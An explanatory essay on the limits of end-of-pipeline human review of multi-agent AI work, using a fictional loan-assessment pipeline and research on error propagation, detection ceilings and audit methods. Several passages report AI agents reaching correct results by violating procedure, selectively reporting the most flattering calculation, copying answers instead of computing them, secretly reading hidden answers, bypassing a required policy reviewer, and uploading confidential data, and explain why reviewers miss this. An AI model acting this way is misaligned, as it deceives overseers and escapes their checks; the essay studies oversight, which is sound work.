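# What End-of-Pipeline Human Review Can and Cannot Catch in Multi-Step Agent Work

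## Multi-step agent work and the reviewer at its end

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and picks the next action, until it judges the task finished. Larger jobs are usually split into several steps, often with a different agent for each. A *pipeline* is a sequence or network of steps, done by one or more agents, in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. An *intermediate output* is anything one step produces for another, such as a search result, a table or a draft, and passing it on is a *handoff*. The *final artifact* is what the pipeline delivers to the person who asked for it, such as a report, a dataset, code or a court filing.

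Often that person is also the only human check. They read the final artifact and approve it or send it back. This catches an error only if the error is still recognisable in what they read and they recognise it.

### Four agents and a manager

A manager at a lending firm wants to know whether Norvane, a fictional manufacturer, can afford another loan. The firm lends only to companies whose total debt is at most 3.5 times their yearly earnings. Four agents work on the question.

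| Agent | What goes in | What comes out | What the manager never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The question and the company's name | A folder of 12 documents | The search terms, and the 140 other hits |
| Extraction | The folder | A table of 30 figures for debt, earnings and sales | The page and column behind each figure, the footnotes, the figures left out |
| Analysis | The table | Ratios and half a page of notes | The formulas, and any calculation tried and dropped |
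| Writing | The ratios and notes | A six-page report | The notes themselves, including doubts that the report omits |

After extraction, no agent handles the filings again, so the writing agent can check a debt figure only against half a page of notes. The *trace* of the run is a fuller record that holds the messages, tool calls, files, intermediate outputs and any reasoning the models wrote down, but the manager receives only the six-page document.

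Products close to this arrangement are on sale. Anthropic's announcement *Agents for financial services* describes ten templates for jobs such as building financial models from filings. A main agent calls on subagents (extra models) to do parts of the work, and users approve it before it reaches a client. When a template runs unattended, compliance and engineering teams can inspect a full audit log, but the people who approve the work may not be on those teams. In the four-agent chain of *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), the second agent receives written summaries of the financial data instead of the data itself. The closest research counterpart is the pipeline in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 540 questions about US company filings. The pipeline retrieves, extracts, calculates and synthesises, and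 it logs the output of every stage.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A *fault* is the cause of an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system. A *failure* is a departure from correct service that reaches the user. In a pipeline, a failure is a final result that doesn't meet the task's requirements.

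Suppose Norvane owes $320 million in long-term loans and $40 million due within the year, and earns $100 million. Its debt is 3.6 times earnings, just over the limit. The extraction agent picks up the long-term line only, which is the fault. The table then holds 320 where it should hold 360, which is the error. The report gives a ratio of 3.2 and recommends the loan, and that is the failure. (Usage varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard that nearly reverses the first two words, so that a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software.)

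A fault need not lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until something activates it. An extraction agent that reads every amount as thousands of dollars makes no error while the filings report in thousands. Zhu and colleagues describe a form on which US investment managers list their holdings, which switched from thousands of dollars to single dollars on 3 January 2023. An agent with this fault would have read the form correctly before that date and been wrong by a factor of a thousand after it. A fault can also produce an error that doesn't affect the result, as when the agent miscopies Norvane's export sales but the analysis never uses them.

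An agent can also reach an acceptable number by the wrong method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the output fell within tolerance, and the laboratory found the substitution only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. This was a fault without a failure if the task was only to produce the number, but a failure that the output didn't reveal if the task included the laboratory's rule about averaging per fly. Specifications often leave this open, and a final reviewer then has to settle it without knowing that the question has come up.

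Such cases are not rare in question answering. *PRO-Step* (2026), which presents a training method for models that answer from retrieved documents, found at least one flawed intermediate step behind 26.8% of the correct answers its method produced. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared, but both mean that a correct answer is weak evidence of sound work behind it. That may not matter much for a single loan, but it matters if the firm takes the good report on Norvane as a reason to trust the same pipeline with the next fifty companies.

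A failure can also appear long after the fault that caused it. Suppose the retrieval agent picks up Norvane's original annual report instead of the corrected version filed four months later. The other three agents do their jobs. The figures are copied accurately, the arithmetic is right and the prose matches the notes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, uses the label "cascade error" for a step that is reasonable given the earlier results it relies on, but wrong because those results were wrong. The failure appears in the final report, and nobody may notice it until Norvane misses a payment a year later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this pattern in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where faults typically entered early in 95 failed runs annotated by a language model.

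When an error occurs many steps before the review, its cause is hard to identify even with good records. For each failing figure, Zhu and colleagues report the first stage whose logged output disagrees with the reference answer, but they warn that this shows where an error first appears, not which stage caused it.

### What the reviewer has to work with

Reviews differ most in what material the reviewer has. In *artifact-only review*, the manager has the task and the six pages, but neither the trace nor the material the agents used. The manager still has some *reference material*, which is anything a reviewer can compare the artifact with, such as knowledge of the industry or a public record. A manager who knows the sector would query a debt of $3.2 million for a company with five factories, but 320 would look no odder to them than 360.

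With the sources added, the manager can open the balance sheet and find the missing $40 million, but still can't see the corrected annual report, because it was never in the folder. Sources can also make a wrong answer look correct. Zhu and colleagues asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 256. The group held 2,854,645 shares, and 256 was the holding of one firm within it. A reviewer who searches the filing for 256 will still find that number.

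A reviewer who has the trace can see the search terms, the 140 other hits and the formulas, and so may finally be able to tell what the corrected report should say. Traces can help reviewers, but they are long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words.

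The last option is for someone to redo the whole job from the original question and compare the results. This check doesn't depend on the pipeline's choice of documents, but it means doing roughly twice the work. Agreement between the two results is weaker evidence if both workers followed the same instructions. When Zhu and colleagues had a programmer rebuild their reference answers from the written rules, without access to their code, 443 of 444 sampled values matched. They note that this shows their code follows the rules, but not that the rules are a correct reading of the filings.

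Actual reviews fall in between, as when a manager opens only two of the twelve sources. The reviewer in an experiment may also be a language model, which can read a 7,000-word log in seconds. A result for a model that has the log is weak evidence about a manager who has six pages and little time to read them.

### Detection and false alarms

Measuring a reviewer's performance requires knowing which artifacts were actually bad. Suppose the lending firm repeats the work behind 200 reports that the manager has already reviewed and finds that 40 were faulty, meaning they broke the task's requirements.

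| | Manager flagged | Manager approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Sound reports | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The *detection rate* is the share of faulty artifacts that the reviewer flags, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound artifacts that the reviewer flags, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. The *detection advantage* is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, here 50 percentage points.

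The subtraction is needed because a detection rate alone doesn't show whether a manager can tell faulty reports from sound ones. A manager who rejects every report detects all the faulty ones but has an advantage of zero, the same as a manager who decides by tossing a coin. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because a manager who approves every report unread would be right about 160 of these 200, or 80%, while detecting none of the faulty ones.

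False alarms also make up a larger share of the manager's flags as agents improve. If only 10 of the 200 reports are faulty and the manager is exactly as good as before, the manager flags 6 faulty reports and 19 sound ones, so about three in four alarms are false. The manager would naturally start flagging fewer reports. Passi and Singh make the related point that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

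### Why review gathers at the end

A manager could in principle stop the pipeline after each step. A review between two steps is a *checkpoint*, and a checkpoint after extraction would have shown somebody the debt table. The best account of why people seldom work this way comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

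The developers worked hard before a run to set limits on the agent and draft plans with it. They rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning. The oversight work they discussed most was review afterwards, and one of them said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?"

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size explains much of this. Their participants cut production work into small pieces, which an agent typically finished in a minute or less, leaving little to watch. Other remarks in the interviews point to the effort of stepping in. One developer said that critiquing every step does not scale. Another found that redirecting an agent that had gone astray did not get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. If stepping in usually ends in a restart, developers lose little by waiting for the result,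 at least on short tasks. This explanation fits much less well for a pipeline that runs for hours, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call for studies of longer work.

Review at the end was often light. Developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. They skimmed, and they checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. They also tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Relying on tests is the most defensible of these habits, but several participants recognized that the guarantee is only as good as the tests. For example, a test that Norvane's ratio equals debt divided by earnings passes with either 320 or 360.

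Participants' practices varied. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while others let agents work on prototypes with little supervision. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all used agents regularly. The interviews also relied on participants' own accounts of what they do, and did not count the errors these habits let through.

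Products have since moved in the same direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of those requests, though they turned down 39% of Claude's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers, who saw the text of the command, refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which has a product to promote, gives no false alarm rate for either, so it is unknown how well each tells dangerous commands from safe ones, but 13.6% is low whatever the false alarm rate. In August 2026 the company began making the automated check the default, and it cites customers whose engineers now receive finished code changes for review.

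When human review moves to the end of the pipeline, reviewers lose sight of the actions the agent takes along the way. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without changing the code that the agent delivers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

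Developers are also delegating part of the final review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegated review to agents more extensively than any other supervisory task, with people coming in after several rounds of agents checking agents. One reason developers gave was that "agents and humans catch different types of errors." If so, the agents have already removed the errors they are good at finding by the time a person reviews the artifact, and that person has to look for the rest.

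## Which errors leave evidence in the final artifact

Even the most careful reader will miss some of the remaining errors. If Norvane owes $360 million and the extraction agent records $320 million, the manager may receive the same six pages, word for word, as if the company really owed $320 million. Other errors change the pages slightly, or only some of the time. Statisticians can measure how much the pages a reviewer might receive differ with and without an error, and that difference limits how well any reviewer can tell the two cases apart.

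### A ceiling on the detection advantage

Suppose the firm runs its pipeline thousands of times and sorts the runs into those with a certain error and those without it. Let P be the distribution of what the reviewer sees in the runs with the error, and Q the distribution in the runs without it. "What the reviewer sees" means the six pages plus anything they compare the pages with. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

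TV(P, Q) = maximum over A of [P(A) − Q(A)] = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here x is one possible view, such as a particular six-page text, A is any set of views, and the sum runs over all possible views. The sum is halved because P's total excess over the other distribution on some views equals its total shortfall on the rest, and the sum counts both. The distance is 0 if the reviewer sees each view equally often with and without the error, and 1 if no view occurs in both kinds of run.

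However a manager decides, their decisions divide all possible views into those they would flag and those they would approve. If F is the flagged set, the detection rate is P(F), the false alarm rate is Q(F), and the detection advantage is P(F) − Q(F). The largest value this advantage can take over all sets is the distance between P and Q, which is therefore the ceiling. A manager who would flag a report on Monday and approve the same report on Friday is in effect mixing several flagging rules, and a mixture can't beat the best rule in it. The best possible reviewer reaches the ceiling by flagging exactly those views that are more probable with the error than without it. The same limit applies to a language model or a committee that sees the same material.

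### What later steps do to the ceiling

Norvane's analysis and writing agents never open the filings, and the *data-processing inequality* covers steps of this kind. If X is the table and Y is a report made from the table alone, then the distance for Y is at most the distance for X:

TV(P_Y, Q_Y) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X)

A reviewer who has the table can use any method of judging the report, because they could run the later agents themselves to produce it. Someone who has only the report can't generally reconstruct the table from it. This is true however capable the later agents are. A good writing agent can still help a real reader, for example by pointing out that a figure is unusually high for the industry, but an ideal reviewer would have noticed that in the table.

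A pipeline can lose much of the evidence of an error even when nobody writes anything false. Suppose the extraction agent sometimes takes Norvane's sales from the wrong column. The sales figure looks implausible in 90% of runs with this fault and 5% of sound runs. For a reviewer who learns only whether the figure looks implausible, the distance between faulty and sound runs is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The writing agent then turns the figure into prose, using the phrase "strong growth" for 80% of implausible figures and 60% of plausible ones. The manager sees only whether the phrase is there. It appears with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.78 in faulty runs and 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.61 in sound runs, so the distance falls to 0.17.

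| What the reviewer sees | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Distance | Chance of a fault, if 10% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An implausible figure | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 67% |
| The phrase "strong growth" | 78% | 61% | 0.17 | 12% |

The last column is based on counts from 1,000 runs, of which 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. An implausible figure appears in 90 of the faulty runs and 45 of the sound ones, so 90 of the 135 runs with such a figure are faulty. The phrase appears in 78 faulty runs and 549 sound ones, so 78 of the 627 runs that contain it are faulty. Reading the phrase should therefore raise a manager's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 12%, which gives them little reason to open a filing.

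The new distance is the old one multiplied by the difference between the writing agent's two rates, 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.17. Another agent that condensed the report just as loosely would reduce the distance to 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034.

Even 0.17 overstates how much the phrase helps the manager. The manager would get that advantage only by flagging every report that contains the phrase, including 61% of all sound reports. A manager who can tolerate false alarms on only 10% of sound reports would have to flag about one in six of the reports with the phrase, picked at random, and would catch about 13% of all faulty reports.

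The inequality does not apply to a step that goes back to the sources, because its input is no longer the table alone. Suppose the writing agent reopens the filing, compares it with the table and prints a warning in 95% of faulty runs and 1% of sound ones. The distance in the report is then at least 0.94, more than the implausible figure gave. The inequality also does not apply to a manager who looks up the filing. A second reading helps less if it repeats the first mistake, for example if the writing agent also takes only the long-term line of Norvane's debt.

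### When the evidence is identical

When the records of a harmful deployment and a harmless one are identical, no reviewer can do better than guess which is which. Behera and Payal (2026) built 272 pairs of simulated deployments to study this case in *Post-Audit Mirage*. In each pair, an agent proposes an update, such as a new rule about which users may reach a restricted service. The records before approval are identical byte for byte, but one deployment later harms people and the other doesn't. The reviewers were nine automatic decision rules, and each made the same decisions in both halves of every pair. The design of the pairs guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show how often real audits face identical records.

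They also worked out the error rate for a reviewer who may decline to decide, with probability r. The reviewer approves with probability p and rejects with probability q, the same in both situations, and p + q = 1 − r. Approval is wrong in one situation and rejection is wrong in the other, so the error rate is at least (1 − r)/2 in at least one of them. A reviewer who declines 20% of the time is still wrong at least 40% of the time in at least one of the two situations.

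New evidence could distinguish the members of each pair. A monitor that counted harmful outcomes after deployment met the study's standard for correct decisions in all 272 pairs once it had 20,000 observations. In further simulations with small differences, rare groups or missing data, it met that standard in only 4 of 18 settings. The lending firm would similarly need new evidence if Norvane's ability to pay depended on whether a customer renews a contract next spring, since neither the report nor the trace can contain that information.

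### Why real reviewers stay below the ceiling

The ceiling is what a reviewer could achieve if they knew exactly how often each possible report occurs with and without the error, overlooked nothing and had unlimited time. Managers have to guess those frequencies from experience, and they also miss errors that are visible in the report. Extra material can never lower the ceiling, but a real reviewer can do worse with it if they spend their hour on a long log and skim the report.

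Nobody at the lending firm knows P and Q, so nobody can calculate the ceiling for an actual pipeline. But a measured detection advantage gives a lower bound on it. The manager who reviewed the 200 reports had an advantage of 50 points, so the distance for those reports was at least 0.50. If a second reviewer reaches 70 points on the same reports with the same material, the first missed evidence that was there. If every reviewer does badly, the evidence may be absent or they may all be overlooking it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

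### Errors that disappear before the output

Software testers have a related problem because a test usually checks only a program's output. Timothy Budd introduced the term *coincidental correctness* in a 1980 dissertation on testing. It now covers any run in which faulty code executes but the output is still right. *Failed error propagation* is a narrower term for runs in which the fault makes the program's internal state wrong, but the error disappears before the output. If the extraction agent ignores short-term debt at a company that has none, the result is coincidentally correct and no error ever occurred. If it miscopies export sales and no later step uses them, the error failed to propagate.

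*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A program should add 2 to a positive number and return the remainder after division by 4, but the faulty version multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. For an input of 5, the correct version computes 7 and the faulty one computes 15, but both return a remainder of 3. For an input of 4, the intermediate values are 6 and 12, and the test exposes the fault because the remainders differ (2 and 0).

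The error vanishes in the first case because taking a remainder sends many different numbers to the same result. Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, proposed measuring this as the information that a step destroys:

Squeeziness = H(input) − H(output)

H is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a value in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible values. One of the paper's examples has six equally likely inputs and two outputs. The inputs might be debt ratios of 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, and the outputs the verdicts "within the limit" and "over the limit". The input entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. If the limit is 3.5, five ratios are within it and one is over. The output entropy is then 0.650 bits, and the squeeziness, which is the difference between the two entropies, is 1.935 bits. Two different ratios picked at random get the same verdict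 two-thirds of the time. If the limit is 3.3, the ratios divide evenly, the squeeziness drops to 1.585 bits, and two different ratios get the same verdict only 40% of the time.

In simulations with a fixed number of inputs, Clark and Hierons found correlations above 0.96 between squeeziness and the probability of such collisions. The measure was a poor guide when the number of inputs varied. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, showed that a function made of several separate copies of another has the same squeeziness but a lower probability of collision. They divided the lost information by H(input), which restored a correlation of at least 0.92 in their simulations. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) found a strong rank correlation between this normalised measure and the probability of failed error propagation in programs with artificial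 faults.

A step can have high squeeziness without reducing total variation distance. An agent that reduces a table of 30 figures to the line "the sales figure looks implausible" destroys nearly all the information in the table, but the total variation distance stays at 0.85, as in the earlier example. Severe condensing doesn't have to hide an error if the agent keeps the evidence of it. A summary that drops only a footnote can do more harm if the footnote contained that evidence.

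### How often errors cancel out in real software

Earlier studies had suggested that masking was common. Jahangirova and colleagues collected rates from about 5% to 78%, though the studies mixed coincidental correctness with failed error propagation and mostly used artificial faults. The 78% came from 12 real faults in a single 1,000-line C program. For their own study, Jahangirova and colleagues used 386 real faults from six Java projects in the Defects4J benchmark. They ran faulty and repaired versions of the same code on the same inputs and compared the executions step by step.

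| What they ran | Runs | Runs with failed error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Single methods with real faults | 258,372 | 0 |
| Single methods with artificial faults | 889,375 | About 3.7% |
| A whole program with real faults | 528 | 60 (11.4%) |

A method is a short block of code that does one job. When single methods with real faults were run, the fault changed something visible outside the method in 53.8% of runs. In the rest, it changed nothing even inside the method, so no error arose inside a method and then disappeared. Jahangirova and colleagues attribute this partly to how the faults were repaired, since about 35% of the methods were fixed by changing the return value or adding an early exit. They also suspect that errors have little chance to disappear because Java programmers tend to divide work into small methods.

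The whole program was Closure Compiler, which shrinks JavaScript files. In this program, some errors did disappear between the faulty method and the final output. The rate of 11.4% is rough because the test files exercised only 22 of the program's 132 faults, and all 60 cases came from four faults, one of which produced 41. Jahangirova and colleagues still concluded that testers of whole systems should check intermediate steps.

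An earlier study of the same benchmark reached a very different result for ordinary tests. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) wrote checks by hand to detect when each fault had made the program's state wrong. They then ran the project developers' own tests. For every test that failed, 38 passed despite a wrong state. These passing tests made up 30% of all tests that entered the faulty method. Excluding Closure Compiler lowered the ratio to about 7 but barely changed the 30% share.

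Much of the conflict probably comes from how the studies define a correct output. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method. Abou Assi and colleagues counted an output as correct if the developers' tests passed, though those tests may check only part of it. A wrong value that no test checks would therefore count as visible in the first study but masked in the second. The inputs also differed, since Jahangirova and colleagues generated theirs to execute the faulty lines. The studies agree that masking becomes more common as more of the program runs between the fault and the check. In all 464 masked tests in a small follow-up by Abou Assi and colleagues, the error disappeared after the faulty function had finished.

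The zero for real faults in single methods also weakens the support for squeeziness. Patel and colleagues tested squeeziness with artificial faults, and Jahangirova and colleagues found that these behave differently from real ones.

Agent pipelines resemble whole programs more than single methods, so some of their errors presumably cancel out too. But these rates don't measure the share of errors that a manager would miss. Failed error propagation leaves a correct output, so it does no harm to a firm that cares only about the output. Norvane's missing $40 million is worse, because the error reaches the recommendation and the manager still can't see it. Abou Assi and colleagues describe a model of testing with four conditions: the program reaches the fault, its state becomes wrong, the error spreads to the final state, and the tester looks at the part that is wrong. Looking is enough for a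 tester who knows the expected output, but the manager ordered the report because they didn't know what it should say.

### What it takes to expose each class of error

The ceiling suggests sorting classes of errors by how little the manager would have to add to the six pages before faulty and sound runs looked different. The sorting below assumes that the reviewer sees only the artifact.

| Class of error | Example in the Norvane report | Least extra material that exposes it |
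|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | Page 2 gives debt of $320 million and earnings of $100 million, but page 5 gives a ratio of 2.3 | None |
| Claim false against public records | The report has Norvane's bond falling due in 2031, but the public prospectus has 2028 | The public record |
| Misreported private source | Norvane's bank disclosed in a confidential letter that the company broke a loan condition, but the report has it meeting every condition | The letter |
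| Omission | The analysis agent noted that the largest customer is leaving, but the report leaves this out | The notes, or a fresh search if no agent ever found the fact |
| Unsound method or selective reporting | The analysis agent tried five definitions of earnings and reported only the most flattering | The trace, including discarded calculations |
| Side effect outside the artifact | The extraction agent uploaded Norvane's confidential accounts to a public file converter | A log of actions, or a look at the outside system |
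| Misread requirement | The agents compared Norvane's present debt with the limit, but the firm's rule also counts the new loan | The firm's rule, or the person who set the task |

Exposing an error here means making it possible to find. The table doesn't show how common each class is, and the same fault can belong in different rows. For example, if the writing agent prints a repayment schedule that includes the $40 million due this year, the wrong debt figure contradicts the schedule, and anyone with the six pages can catch it. If the agent prints only the total, the manager needs the balance sheet to find the error.

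False claims about public records and misreported private sources differ mainly in who can check them. Any manager with time can look up a bond in public records, but checking a private letter requires permission to read it, which a reviewer outside the deal team may not have. In both cases, the manager must also pick the right sentence to check, and an incorrect date doesn't stand out.

An omission is harder to spot because there is no sentence to check. Sometimes the missing fact still exists somewhere in the run. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes subtasks whose results never reach the agent that writes the final verdict. The missing part may also be only a few words. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), 10 to 13% of summarising agents' outputs removed all sign that a claim was unverified. If the retrieval agent never found the fact, its notes won't help, and a manager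 needs to search for it independently.

A reviewer can check every source and every sum and still miss selective reporting. Suppose an agent calculates a ratio using five definitions of earnings and reports only one result. Each definition may be defensible, and the reported ratio may be correct under the one the agent chose. Redoing the analysis may not reveal the selection either, since a second analyst might choose the same definition for honest reasons. The evidence is in the other four attempts, which appear only in the trace.

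*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of side effects, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An auditor who knows which outside systems the agent touched can check for this kind of harm without the trace by inspecting those systems directly, such as the customer's account or a file converter.

Whether a manager catches a misread requirement depends more on whether they set the task than on any document. If they did, they may see at once that the ratio leaves out the new loan. A colleague who reviews the report from a one-line request can't see the omission, and may find that every figure matches its source, as the 256 shares did in Zhu and colleagues' Take-Two question.

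### When the right answer came by the wrong route

An agent can break a rule and still deliver the right figure, as in the fruit fly experiment. Its report may then be identical to one produced properly, in which case the text gives a reviewer no evidence of the violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches a correct end state by violating mandatory constraints.

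In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automated checker read the traces of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database and the agent's last message. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure. One frequent violation, found in 128 of 140 traces, was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The instructions forbade this, but it would rarely matter to a customer. The checker also flagged runs where the agent skipped a required tool and did the calculation itself, which is more serious because the calculation may be wrong next time.

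Whether it matters how the agent got a result depends on what the result is for. If the manager needs one ratio and can confirm it with a calculator and the balance sheet, they can ignore the agent's method. The method matters if the result is a forecast of next year's earnings, because nobody can check the forecast yet and the method is the main reason to believe it. It also matters when the firm plans to rely on the pipeline again. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists agents that were supposed to reproduce figures by running scripts but got the right figures by copying them from text files that happened to be there.

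Some rules serve purposes other than making the answer correct. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent company workflows, found that one workflow bypassed the only reviewer equipped with the company's policy in 62.1% of episodes. If the law requires that review, skipping it is a breach even when the decision is sound. Of the episodes that showed signs of drift in another workflow, later agents caught 62.5% before anything reached the customer. Of those 60 catches, 35 happened at the sales representative's decision to send. Someone who saw only what the customer received would not learn how much depended on that step, and might remove it to save time.

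A firm that cares how an agent reached its result has to ask for evidence of the process. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding when company agents are fit to deploy, requires observable evidence for any rule about process, such as retrieved sources, tool calls or changes of state. A summary of the run is often not enough. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that try a cheap model first and pay for a larger one only when needed. The program that chooses between them must not look at the correct answer beforehand. A program that does look can produce the same final answer, number of calls and cost as one that doesn't, and an auditor who sees only these cannot tell the two programs apart.

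Even a full log may not show the cheating if the program doesn't record what it read. Hu and colleagues addressed this by rerunning the program from the same point with only the hidden answer changed. A program that isn't reading the answer makes the same next move, because nothing it is allowed to see has changed. Their automated audit caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads they had planted and raised no false alarms on clean runs, though it can find only the kinds of cheating it tests for. The lending firm could similarly rerun the analysis with a debt limit of 3.0 instead of 3.5 and see whether the agent chooses a different one of the five definitions of earnings.

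## How rewriting and handoffs remove the evidence

Agents in a pipeline usually calculate from, condense or rephrase what they receive, and any of these steps can remove the evidence a reader would need to notice an earlier error. A later agent that sees only the new text can't recover that evidence, because of the data-processing inequality. The Norvane pipeline could lose evidence in at least four ways.

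| Change | What one agent has | What the next one gets |
|---|---|---|
| A figure becomes narrative | Debt of $320 million, earnings of $100 million | "Norvane carries moderate debt" |
| A caveat disappears | "$320 million, may leave out loans due this year" | $320 million |
| Sources merge | $320 million in the original annual report, $360 million in the corrected one | "Filings put debt at about $340 million" |
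| A guess becomes a premise | "Assume that the largest customer renews" | A sales forecast, and later a repayment plan based on it |

The merged figure of $340 million is especially hard for a manager to check. It appears in neither filing, so a search for it finds nothing, and the report no longer shows that the filings disagree. The forecast and the repayment plan both depend on the guess that the customer will renew, but they look like two separate reasons to lend.

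### A false figure passes through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures in a pipeline much like the lending firm's and followed them to the final report. The pipeline had four language models. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text, so only the Researcher saw the filings.

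The questions came from FinanceBench, a benchmark about US company filings, and 140 of them had numerical answers suited to the experiment. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Their illustration starts with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses it to calculate an 8.3% rise. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and adds a cause, supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves. By this point the false figure comes with an explanation, which makes a reader less likely to question it.

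Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which they told to act as a forensic auditor but gave no sources. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values, including the correct answers.

| Output checked | GPT-4o, no sources | Matching program, with reference values | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
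| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the loss happened when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the Writer's prose added to it. The Reviewer made little difference. In the final text, both detectors missed the same 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%).

These rates have two weaknesses as measures of hidden error. The denominator is 346 at every stage, so a false figure that the Writer left out also counts as missed, although it may have done no harm. There is also no false alarm rate for GPT-4o, so its detection advantage is unknown.

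In a second experiment, other models looked for the false figures in the Researcher's output, again without sources. This was the easiest version of the task. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four models did better on percentages (71 to 98%) than on dollar amounts (49 to 86%). Singh and Pawar say this is because a margin 30 points too high looks absurd, while a cost figure 13% too high is within the normal range for a large company. Norvane's missing $40 million is an error of 11%, smaller than any change to a dollar amount in the experiment.

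### The model and its checkpoints

Singh and Pawar describe what happens to an error as a *Markov process*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The four states are a raw fact, a derived calculation, narrative and, finally, "invisible". They place a checkpoint, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. The gate is the matching program again. If it finds a false figure, it adds a correction for the next agent to use. The *escape probability* is the share of errors that a gate fails to flag, and the model multiplies the three to predict how many errors reach the final report:

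P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The escape probabilities rise from 24.6% to 89.3%, which Singh and Pawar read as a measure of how irreversible each transformation is. They advise placing the first checkpoint between the Researcher and the Analyst and the second between the Analyst and the Writer. They consider the third not worthwhile when resources are short.

Much of the rise probably comes from how the rates were calculated. The three rates appear to be shares of all 346 planted false figures, because the published confidence intervals are about as wide as 346 cases would give. But many of those figures were no longer in the text when it reached the later gates. The last column below divides each gate's catches by the number of false figures still in the text at that gate.

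| Gate | Published escape probability | False figures still in the text | Escape probability among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to Writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 56% |

By this measure, errors are still harder to catch in narrative than in calculations, but the middle step hardly differs from the first, and the final check catches nearly half of the errors that reach it.

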